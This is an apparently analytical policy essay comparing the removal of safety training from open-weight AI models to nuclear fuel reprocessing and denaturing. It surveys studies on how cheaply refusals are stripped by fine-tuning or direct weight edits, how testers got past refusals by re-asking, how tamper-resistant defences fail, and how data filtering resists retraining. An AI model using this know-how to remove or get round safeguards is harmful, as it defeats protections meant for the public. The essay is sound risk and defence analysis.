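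The released model never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there was no ability for removing its safeguards to expose. Training on hacking puzzles also added little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version of the model could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches. These weaknesses would affect any long task, and the training did little to correct them.

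The altered model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests, and about the same as o3 on a set of outside biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the altered model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

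The study suggests that unlocking an ability is much easier than adding one, even for the company that built the model. But gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so further training of the same kind had little left to improve, and a less thoroughly trained model might gain more. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, because it wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist datasets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not try restoring the documents on dangerous subjects that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A determined attacker might do better than they did.

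When training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out the most hazardous material and roughly halved several of the biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut. Reducing the training data on a subject evidently does not remove the model's ability in it.

Such testing has since become a standard recommendation. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for developers to test models under hostile fine-tuning before releasing their weights. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), there is no settled way to do this rigorously, because nobody knows how to estimate the worst that a realistic attacker could achieve.

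### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since that study, particularly at hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

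One of the institute's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled after about step 11. Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 on average, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on different simulated networks, so nobody can say exactly how far ahead of it these models are, but gpt-oss could not finish even the easy networks unaided.

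Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading models on the hardest work. TechInformed reports that it failed to take control of the software in any of 41 tasks involving the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. Open-weight models can still do damage. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, for about $1,000 each. That month, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. In general ability, the lag has averaged about four months since January, by Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks.

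The ability that OpenAI could not add to gpt-oss in 2025 appeared in other developers' models within about a year, through ordinary progress. A would-be attacker in 2025 might have done better to wait for the next release than to spend a million dollars on fine-tuning.

Several of these models also refuse few dangerous requests, so fine-tuning has little to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI, a safety charity, set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

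Some such refusals would have been wrong, since many of these tasks have legitimate uses. But where a model has a dangerous ability and doesn't refuse to use it, the first premise fails, because the recipient can use the ability as it stands. Releasing such a model is more like shipping separated plutonium than spent fuel, and controlling fine-tuning would not reduce the danger.

### Whether the dangerous part is a separate thing

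In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) dispute the assumption, made in the argument so far, that a model either has or lacks a dangerous ability, as a fuel rod has or lacks plutonium. They argue that nuclear programmes have a sharp line between civil and military use, because a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing its fuel. They overstate this when they say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, as the French and Japanese programmes show, but their argument requires only that most power stations do without it. For AI, they write, "no narrow capability or 'mode' separates peaceful and harmful" systems. A model that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

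Plutonium is a distinct substance that chemists can separate and inspectors can weigh. If Klyman and Piliero are right, a model's weights contain nothing comparable. The same knowledge would be both useful and harmful, so a developer could not leave out the harmful knowledge without losing the useful knowledge.

Cybersecurity fits their description well. Someone repairing a flaw in a program has to find it and understand how it could be exploited, and so does an attacker. Hacking also draws on more general skills. Poor management of long tasks held gpt-oss back in the hacking tests, and any developer who wants a model to do office work or write software will try to fix that. A model that improves at such work will probably improve at hacking too, even if no one trains it to hack.

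Some hazardous biological knowledge is specialised enough that a model can do without it and remain useful for most purposes. O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on data with text about hazardous biology filtered out. When they scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options for clues, the filtered models did no better than chance on the hazardous questions. The researchers saw no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and reasoning.

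O'Brien and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, which a developer can find and leave out. General tendencies, such as a readiness to produce abusive text, do not depend on precise knowledge, and filtering has not reliably prevented them. Hacking seems to fall between the two, because it involves precise facts about particular programs but also reasoning and persistence that a model picks up from almost all of its training data.

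How cleanly a dangerous subject can be removed is probably a matter of degree, even within the life sciences. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered medical text out of the training data of small models. It then tested the models with a score that rises as the probability they assign to correct answers falls. For the largest model, with about a billion weights, filtering raised the score by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology and 0.03 on general subjects. The tests differ, so the ratios are only indicative, but the loss in biology seems to have been about a third of the loss in medicine, and general knowledge was hardly affected. A developer who removes a dangerous subject should expect to damage related subjects too, which would affect virologists more than lawyers.

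Knowledge left out in this way may also be easy to put back. The same billion-weight model needed only about 100,000 words and word fragments of medical papers to predict the text of such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Predicting text is a less demanding test than answering medical questions, but the result shows how further training can add an ability that a model lacks.

Klyman and Piliero are therefore right about hacking, but their claim is too broad for some specialised knowledge. They also overlook the one separation that developers do make. Refusal training gives a model something very like a peaceful mode, in which it helps with chemistry but declines to help with nerve agents. In the Llama and Qwen models, however, the refusals were easy to separate from everything else, while dangerous knowledge is often harder to separate. Reprocessing spent fuel separates out the dangerous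 material itself, which requires a shielded plant.

### Training as the dangerous step

If a model's abilities come mostly from its original training, uranium enrichment may be a better comparison than reprocessing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares the supply chains for enriched uranium and trained models. Mining and milling turn ore into uranium concentrate, and enrichment turns that into low- or high-grade uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training uses the chips to produce a model below or above some level of ability. Belfield makes the same comparison.

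*Computing Power* acknowledges in a footnote that the steps do not match exactly. Enrichment processes uranium, while training uses chips to process data, so a chip is more like a single centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant.

Limits on training look enforceable by the tests that applied to reprocessing, because training needs large, specialised facilities that are hard to hide, and few companies supply the equipment. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, whereas each kind of sensitive equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

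But training fails the test of separability, because nobody can have a useful model without training one. Enrichment has the same problem, since most power reactors need enriched uranium, and governments deal with it by regulating according to grade. Power reactors use uranium enriched to a few percent, and bombs normally need far more. An equivalent limit for AI would allow training up to some level of ability and restrict it above that. But highly enriched uranium has few uses, as *Computing Power* also acknowledges, whereas a highly capable model has very many. A limit on general ability would therefore take away much of what people want from AI, while a strict limit on grade does little to hinder the nuclear industry. Limiting particular dangerous abilities looks more promising where those abilities can be separated.

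The evidence on where ability comes from mostly favours the enrichment mapping. Removing safeguards left the Llama models' knowledge unchanged, larger models knew more, and OpenAI's extra training added little to gpt-oss's ability. If the mapping is right, the most dangerous step is usually complete before the developer shares the model. The developer then makes the main decisions by choosing what the model learns and whether to release it, and a rule about what recipients do with the model applies only after that step.

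The two mappings can both be partly right. Enrichment describes how a model gets its ability, while reprocessing describes what keeps a recipient from using it. The release of the weights comes between these two stages, and *Computing Power* found no clear nuclear parallel for it. If a released model has a dangerous ability but refuses to use it, removing the safeguards is still a separate step, and how much protection the refusals offer depends on how hard they are to remove.

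## What it costs to remove refusal training

The comparison holds only if removing safeguards is at least somewhat like reprocessing, which is expensive, slow and hard to hide. Price alone would be a poor test, because the main obstacle to a small plutonium plant seemed to be the risk of being noticed. A fair account of removing refusals therefore has to include the skill, time, equipment and money required, the damage to the model, and the risk of being noticed.

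### Prices in 2023 and 2024

The best-known figure comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues spent less than $0.20 fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction, which they checked with 330 instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. Developers typically use thousands or millions of examples to train a model to refuse, so undoing that training took a tiny fraction of the effort. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI brief for policymakers, members of the same team pointed out that the altered model also helped with tasks that were not in the ten examples, and inferred that the fine-tuning had exposed behaviour the model already had.

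GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, however, so OpenAI did the training on its own servers for a paying customer and could in principle have noticed what the customer was doing. Screening the customer's data would not have been enough, because ten examples with nothing openly harmful in them had much the same effect. Both sets of examples also worked on Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, where no provider could screen the data.

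Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned only open-weight models, spending less than $200 and using a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Their largest model, with 70 billion weights, refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests afterwards. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, removed the safeguards from a newer Llama model with 70 billion weights in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and from one with 8 billion weights in five minutes for less than $0.50. A different method reduced the times to 30 minutes for the larger model and one minute for the smaller. By Volkov's count, the GPU time needed to remove a model's safeguards fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

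These prices cover only computing. Volkov reused training examples from earlier studies in the same series, and the $2.50 excludes the cost of anyone's time or expertise. It also paid only for removing refusals, while Wallace and colleagues gave their imagined attacker a million dollars or more to add dangerous abilities as well.

Even with a few thousand dollars of skilled labour added, the total would be tiny compared with the cost of reprocessing. Large commercial reprocessing plants cost billions of dollars. A plant for a small weapons programme would cost far less, but even at a thousandth of that price it would cost millions.

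### Skill, time and equipment

The larger change since 2024 has been in who can do the work. In May 2026, journalists at the Financial Times used freely available software to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to the Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The software edits the weights directly rather than fine-tuning the model, but it produces the same kind of altered model.

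The software's developer told the journalists that a version of Google's Gemma 4 without safeguards was ready 90 minutes after the model's release. Volkov reports that in 2024 it took 20 days for anyone to publish a good altered copy of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3. The comparison is loose because the models and the people were different, but it suggests that model developers can no longer count on even a few weeks' delay. Google responded that all open models face this problem.

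Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removing safeguards may once have taken a more informed and persistent person but is now much easier for an average person. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that the task used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and now requires an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400.

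That can be true only of fairly small models. At the common size of two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes and one with 405 billion takes up 810, more than any cheap laptop can hold. Conventional fine-tuning needs several times as much memory. Volkov cites a figure of more than 780 gigabytes for a model with 65 billion weights, which would take up only 130 gigabytes by itself. By 2024, though, methods that need less memory had made it possible to fine-tune a model of about that size on one GPU.

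Anyone who wants to use a large model has to own or rent machines that can run it, whether or not they alter it, so removing the safeguards takes little extra equipment. A power company, by contrast, has no reason to own a shielded plant for dissolving spent fuel. A state that wanted one would have to build it, and even the estimate for quick construction that GAO examined in 1978 was four to six months.

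Most people who use altered models avoid even these small costs, because somebody else has already removed the safeguards. The software's developer told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. That is about 3,700 downloads per model, although one person can download a model many times. The number of people with the skill to remove safeguards is therefore a poor guide to how many can use a model without them. Each team that reprocesses fuel, by contrast, has to do the work itself and repeat it for every tonne.

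### Twenty-one models under the same attacks

Demonstrations like these leave room for doubt, since researchers choose which models to attack and are more likely to publish successes. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with the same set of attacks and measurements. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Some had only been pretrained, others had also been post-trained, and five were versions of a single Llama model to which other researchers had added defences against tampering.

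The researchers used nine kinds of tampering. Two imitated a developer adapting a model with harmless data, and six trained the model on harmful material. The ninth left the weights unchanged and interfered with the model's internal calculations as it ran. For each combination of model and attack, a program tried 40 variants and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers.

The researchers measured safety with an automated grader, which scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original exam score.

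Without that condition, the results would have exaggerated the danger. When the program maximised harmful answers regardless of other effects, one Qwen model with 8 billion weights fell from 59 to 18 percent on the exam. A model that impaired may comply with every request but be of little practical help. The exam seems to be a reasonable proxy for other abilities. When a model lost a tenth or more of its exam score, it usually lost at least as much in mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions.

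Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one attack that met this condition. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Average scores for the six kinds of harmful training ranged only from 0.76 to 0.84, so an attacker would not have needed to know which method was best.

The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes its sample as 21 of the most popular open-weight models, but most are different sizes and versions from three families, so the evidence is somewhat narrower than it looks. The models with no post-training had no refusal training to lose. Mistral's post-trained model scored 0.64 before any tampering, so it started with little protection. The Llama models are the strongest evidence, because Meta is known to have given them substantial safety training.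 The undefended version with 8 billion weights averaged 0.85 after malicious tampering.

The results appear to carry over to larger models. In a smaller set of trials, Hossain and colleagues trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on harmful material, and it scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version under the same kind of attack. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 0.86, against 0.81 for its smaller relative, and a second attack brought both to nearly 0.9. These trials covered only two larger models, but Wallace and colleagues and the Safety Gap study had already removed most refusals from models with up to 405 billion weights. Larger models need more computing to alter, but there is no sign so far that refusals become hard to remove above a certain size.

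Added defences made little difference. The most resistant of the five defended Llama models had a worst score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But before any tampering, it answered only 18 percent of the exam questions correctly, while the undefended model answered about 45 percent correctly. Part of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Another defence preserved the model's ability but left its worst score at 0.87.

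Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion weights:

- Four left the average score after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended score, on both of the post-trained models.
- Two cut the Llama models' exam results to less than a quarter of what they had been, and the average score after tampering was still at least 0.70.
- One lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

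The defences did better against a much weaker attack, which used a short training run on mostly harmless data. After the researchers tuned one defence for this attack, it reduced a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might stop a careless or half-hearted attempt. Like TamperBench, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports weak protection against a determined attempt, with a few dozen examples and a few minutes being enough to undo current tamper-resistant training.

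Low prices also make it difficult for a defence to add a meaningful expense. A defence that made safeguard removal ten times as expensive would raise Volkov's $2.50 to $25. Casper and colleagues similarly note that even when a model can withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, running those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether obtaining suitable training data could be a more serious obstacle.

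### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat on popular datasets with no harmful purpose, and both models became more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than after deliberate attacks. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists similar findings from other researchers, including one in which training on school mathematics weakened a Llama model's safeguards.

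In TamperBench, the undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 0.35 after training on harmless data, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. Most developers would probably see a smaller effect from harmless data, because the program searched for the most damaging variant. One of the added defences lowered the harmless-data average to 0.26, so defences that fail against an attacker may still be of some use to a customer who means no harm.

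Researchers have several explanations for why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget its earlier safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. Others blame a few unusual examples in the data, or training that changes the weights too aggressively. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests towards a refusal. The paper argues that this would also explain why developers can recover lost refusals. If so, a conscientious developer could find and repair the damage, but only if they knew to test for it.

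Reprocessing never happens by accident, because someone has to decide to build a plant and put fuel through it. A badly run reactor can melt its fuel or contaminate the countryside, but it cannot leave its operator with separated plutonium. In this respect reprocessing differs in kind from fine-tuning, whereas the differences in money and time, however large, are only of degree.

An inspector who finds separated plutonium knows that somebody separated it deliberately and only has to find out why. Weakened refusals are much weaker evidence of intent. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high school students, trusts the original safety training and does not notice that some of it has gone. A strict rule against removing safeguards would make this company an offender, but a rule that excused accidents would give deliberate offenders a defence. The extent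 of the loss would help to tell the two apart, since fine-tuning a model as a tutor would probably not make it stop refusing almost everything.

Even deliberate removal can have a legitimate purpose. NPR mentions cybersecurity research, and police forces that might use an altered model to simulate terrorist attacks. But accidental removal is a more serious problem for the comparison. The first test of a controllable step was that peaceful users could do without it, and people who fine-tune a model for peaceful purposes sometimes remove its safeguards by accident.

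### The chance of being noticed

Inspectors can discover that spent fuel has been taken from storage because it is missing, but altering a downloaded model leaves the original in place and only adds a second file. A ten-minute job on a private computer also looks like any other computer work, and rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing would not cover it.

Developers cannot monitor downloaded models, so outsiders mostly see the altered versions that people choose to publish. NPR reports that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, listed more than 6,000 models altered by directly editing their weights, up from about 600 in 2024. The number of private copies is unknown.

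Closed models are the exception, because a company that fine-tunes its model for customers can check their identities, inspect their data and test the result before giving them access. None of these checks is perfect, as the ten innocuous-looking examples showed, but they give the company a chance to object. The twenty-cent result came from a closed model, where fine-tuning is easiest to supervise.

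The premise that removing refusal training is costly and visible is false for open-weight models. The only cost that comes close to being substantial is the hardware for very large models, which anyone who wants to use those models has to pay for anyway. The reprocessing column below is less precise because commercial plants do a different job from a small weapons plant and some of the costs have no common unit.

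| Cost | Removing refusals from an open-weight model | Reprocessing spent fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Less than $2.50 of computing for 70 billion weights in 2024 | Billions of dollars for a large commercial plant; no comparable figure for a small weapons plant |
| Skill | Little with ready-made software, and none to download an altered model | Specialists in handling highly radioactive material; no comparable figure |
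| Time | Less than ten minutes in a 2026 test | Four to six months to build a small plant, on an estimate GAO thought possible but not highly probable |
| Equipment | Little beyond what running the model requires | A shielded, specialised plant |
| Loss of quality | At most a tenth of the exam score in the TamperBench attacks that counted | No comparable figure; plutonium from power-station fuel is usable in weapons but less convenient |
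| Risk of being noticed | Very low on a private machine; no measured rate | Substantial, according to the agencies GAO consulted; no measured rate |

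## Whether a model can be released in a form that resists alteration

Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. A developer who still wants to share the model could try to change it so that removing its safeguards becomes expensive or gains the attacker nothing.

Resistance to alteration would be a barrier built into the model rather than a rule about its use. A supplier's right to withhold consent to reprocessing is a rule, and it works only while someone can see what the recipient is doing and has the means to object. A barrier, such as the radiation from spent fuel, affects everyone who handles the product, honest or not, but the supplier cannot strengthen it after delivery. A barrier in a downloaded model would have to be much stronger than the one in a fuel rod, because no inspector tracks the copies.

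### Denatured plutonium

In 1946, American officials hoped to build a barrier of this kind into nuclear material. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed that an international authority take over every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to the large reactors that make plutonium. Countries and companies could carry on the safe activities themselves. One way to make an activity safe was to denature the material it used, by mixing the plutonium or uranium-235 with something that spoiled it for bombs but left it just as useful in a reactor.

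The added substance was another isotope of the same element, with the same chemistry but a different atomic mass. Reprocessing is a chemical process, so it cannot remove the isotope. A state that wanted to remove it would need an isotope separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, where the United States had enriched uranium during the war, though a smaller one would do. According to the report, this would require "a large effort" and considerable scientific and engineering skill.

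The technical details were secret, and some of the public thought denaturing was a complete solution. Less than two weeks after the report came out, twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project said in a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had helped write the report. They estimated that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but that a state that already had the plants might need only some months. In some cases denatured material could still make a weapon, though a much less effective one.

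Even supporters of denaturing wanted it only in combination with a legal monopoly, under which the authority alone could own uranium mines and plutonium-producing reactors. The discovery of a mine or reactor in anyone else's hands would then be sufficient warning, whatever its owner claimed to want it for, and denaturing would give other governments time to act. Governments never adopted the plan. They settled for national reactors under international inspection, which the report had specifically rejected as incapable of giving reasonable security.

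A state could defeat denaturing either by removing the added isotope or by learning to make a bomb with the isotope still there. The report described the second as unlikely without a major scientific effort but acknowledged that it might become possible, and for plutonium it did. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a device made with what it called reactor-grade plutonium, which contains more of the unwanted isotopes than weapon-makers prefer. It disclosed the test in 1977. The government has never published the exact mixture, and "reactor-grade" covered a wider range in 1962 than it does now, so the test is weaker evidence about ordinary power-station fuel than the term suggests. Even so, the test made it hard to argue that an unfavourable mixture of isotopes would stop a capable state.

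Later in 1977, dozens of governments began the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which ran until 1980. Among other things, they looked for ways of using nuclear fuel that would be harder to turn to weapons, but they found no technical fix. They concluded that technical measures could do a lot to prevent theft by a small group but much less to stop a state that owned the plants, and they regarded the spread of nuclear weapons as mainly a political problem.

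A barrier that stops amateurs from altering a model gives less protection when they can download one that an expert has already altered. That limits how much the distinction between thieves and states helps with AI, even though many of the people a developer worries about are amateurs.

### Training a model to resist

Tamper resistance is how well a model's safeguards survive deliberate changes to its weights. Developers can try to increase it by preparing the model, before release, for the hostile fine-tuning it is likely to undergo afterwards. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen methods of doing this, twelve of them published since 2025.

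An attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable, so a defence can work by preventing either. Zloczower and colleagues call the first approach anchoring, because it is meant to keep the model refusing however it is trained. The second, which they call self-destruction, lets the model learn to comply but is designed so that the same training ruins its general ability.

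Both approaches change what the developer's own training aims at. Ordinary safety training adjusts the weights, written θ, to make a number called the loss as small as possible:

L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

The first term is small when the model refuses harmful requests, and the second is small when it does harmless tasks well. One family of defences adds a term about the future:

L_def(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

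Here θ′ stands for the weights after a short simulated attack, *R* is a penalty for an outcome the developer does not want, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. *R* is large in anchoring if the attacked model complies with harmful requests, and in self-destruction if it is still useful. In both cases, training searches for weights that make the model behave well now and would also thwart the simulated attack.

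Other methods don't use the simulation. Some train the model to keep refusing when its weights or internal activity change slightly. Others scramble how the model represents harmful material, or tie harmful and useful abilities together so that improving one damages the other.

All fifteen methods assume a limited attacker, such as one who makes only a small change or trains only briefly. The developer has to set that limit before release, and the attacker, who then has the weights, decides how long to train. With enough training, the model leaves the region the defence covered, and nothing returns it there. More effort by the developer does not solve the problem, because the attacker always chooses after the developer does.

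Another weakness of self-destruction is that someone who ruins a copy of a model can start again from the original file, whereas a state that spoils its plutonium in a failed attempt has lost the plutonium.

To see how much this matters in practice, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They attacked each defended model at three strengths, making 72 runs in total, and kept training for longer than is normal in a fixed test. At 21 points in each run they measured the model's general ability and its harmfulness, which they scored from 0 to 1 by how useful its answers to harmful requests were.

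All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.37 on average, and the smallest rise was 0.02. The defences made almost no difference on Llama 3.1 under the strongest attack, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

Some results were better for the defenders. One defence kept harmfulness on the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout. But the defended Zephyr scored only 0.43 on tests of general ability before anyone attacked it, compared with 0.66 for the undefended version, so honest users would have had a much less capable model. The same defence on a Qwen model let harmfulness rise to 0.24, but general ability fell from 0.46 to 0.26, which leaves an attacker with a weak model. On Llama 2, by contrast, one attacked model became both more harmful and more capable, with harmfulness rising from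 0.01 to 0.39 and general ability from 0.45 to 0.54.

Zloczower and colleagues describe most of the defences as delaying an attack rather than preventing it. The defences may not even delay it much, because harmfulness usually rose during the first pass through the training examples, at about the same stage as in the undefended models. The scientists of 1946 could promise a delay of a year or more because an isotope separation plant takes that long to build and run. Fine-tuning has no comparable obstacle, since more training takes only a little more computer time.

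The study used only one set of harmful examples, ran each combination only once, and tested none of the defences that scramble the model's representation of harmful material. Its results still agree with those of TamperBench, which used other attacks and mostly other defences. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel acknowledge that researchers have criticised tamper-resistant designs for weakening useful abilities or being easy to get round, but they think it is far too early to dismiss these designs, and they call for more investment. Their advice is reasonable for research, since somebody may yet find a method that does not depend on guessing how long the attacker will train, but a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model today has no such method.

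These failures probably have a common cause. Earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues quote describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. If that is right, a defence added at the end of training is another wrapper, and the file the attacker downloads still contains the ability underneath.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues' study of filtered biology data, is the fullest public test of how much protection this gives.

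The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion words and word fragments. The last 50 billion, used in a final stage of training, included more instructions and specialist text. The researchers filtered the data in two steps. First, a program searched every document for terms that another language model had collected from about 24,000 papers related to hazardous biology. About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, then judged whether each remaining document was really about a hazardous subject. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model.

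The strictest version of the filter left out the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.4 percent of documents from the main stage and 9.4 percent from the closing stage. A milder version used the classifier in the closing stage and removed 5.0 percent there, so the classifier accepted nearly half of the documents that the keyword search alone would have removed in that stage. The filtered models were trained on as much text in total as the unfiltered one, because the researchers replaced what they removed or repeated some of what was left.

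O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million words and word fragments of text on hazardous biology, over 10,000 steps. As far as they could find, this was more than anyone had used to attack a comparable defence. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. The best defences added after training failed more than ten times sooner, and earlier studies had undone such defences within a few hundred steps at most.

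Filtering also avoids a weakness of refusal training, which honest customers can undo by accident when they fine-tune a model. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the added defences quickly wore off, but the filtered models knew no more about hazardous biology than before. A company that adapts a filtered model cannot accidentally restore the missing knowledge unless its own data contains it.

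The filtered models showed no loss on tests of 53 subjects outside biology, including law and philosophy, or on tests of reading comprehension and common sense about everyday objects.

Filtering outlasts refusal training, most likely because a model's willingness to answer extends across subjects, while knowledge has to be learned piece by piece. Fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals on almost every subject, but training a model on ten facts about viruses teaches it only those facts and perhaps a few more that follow from them.

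Filtering does not guarantee that a model will resist retraining, however. Zloczower and colleagues' warning about fixed tests applies here too, because the attack ran for a fixed 10,000 steps. It took about 17 hours on two powerful GPUs, which anyone could rent for a few hundred dollars at most. Its text amounted to less than a thousandth of the model's original training data. An attacker with more text and more time would presumably succeed eventually, since the unfiltered model learned the subject by training on such text. Glarou and Jaggi's smaller model caught up with far less text, though only at predicting medical papers, so the amount of training needed to restore knowledge could lie anywhere in a wide range.

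The size of the models is another reason for caution. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the hazardous biology questions, and did not try to match the best models of that size. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from related science that the filter had left in, so the same filter may not be enough for it.

One of their failed experiments resembles denaturing more closely than anything else in the study. Besides leaving out hazardous papers, the researchers had a language model rewrite them with false information and added the results to the final stage of training. They hoped to spoil the subject for the model, much as an added isotope was meant to spoil plutonium. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous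 questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. Producing consistent falsehoods across thousands of papers was also difficult.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

Denatured plutonium looked much less promising after a state made a bomb without removing the unwanted isotopes. A model trained on filtered data has a similar weakness, because the user can supply the missing information along with the question.

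O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, which models answered either from memory or with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Given the summary, filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. A defence called circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, made models worse at using the summaries. It also complemented filtering against several other kinds of attack. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

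This may matter less than it first appears because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can find the right paper with a search tool could simply read it, and the model would add little. That argument is convincing for questions whose answers are stated in one paragraph. Their test contained only such questions, and a non-expert could easily answer them from the summary. The argument is weaker for a model that can search for hours, read hundreds of papers and combine what it finds. When OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, a web browser contributed a good part of the improvement in biology.

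How much protection filtering gives therefore depends partly on how easy the dangerous knowledge is to find elsewhere. A filtered model with a browser can recover most of what is in open journals, but if the knowledge is scattered, unpublished or hard to recognise, its absence from the model is a real obstacle.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could use this weakness. The developer could leave hazardous biology out of the model, keep it in a separate database, and connect the two only for users it trusts, such as virologists. This would restrict dangerous knowledge without denying it to the people who need it. Like the plan of 1946, it combines a barrier with a rule. It would not work for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the documents can connect them to the model.

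### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the skill of hacking

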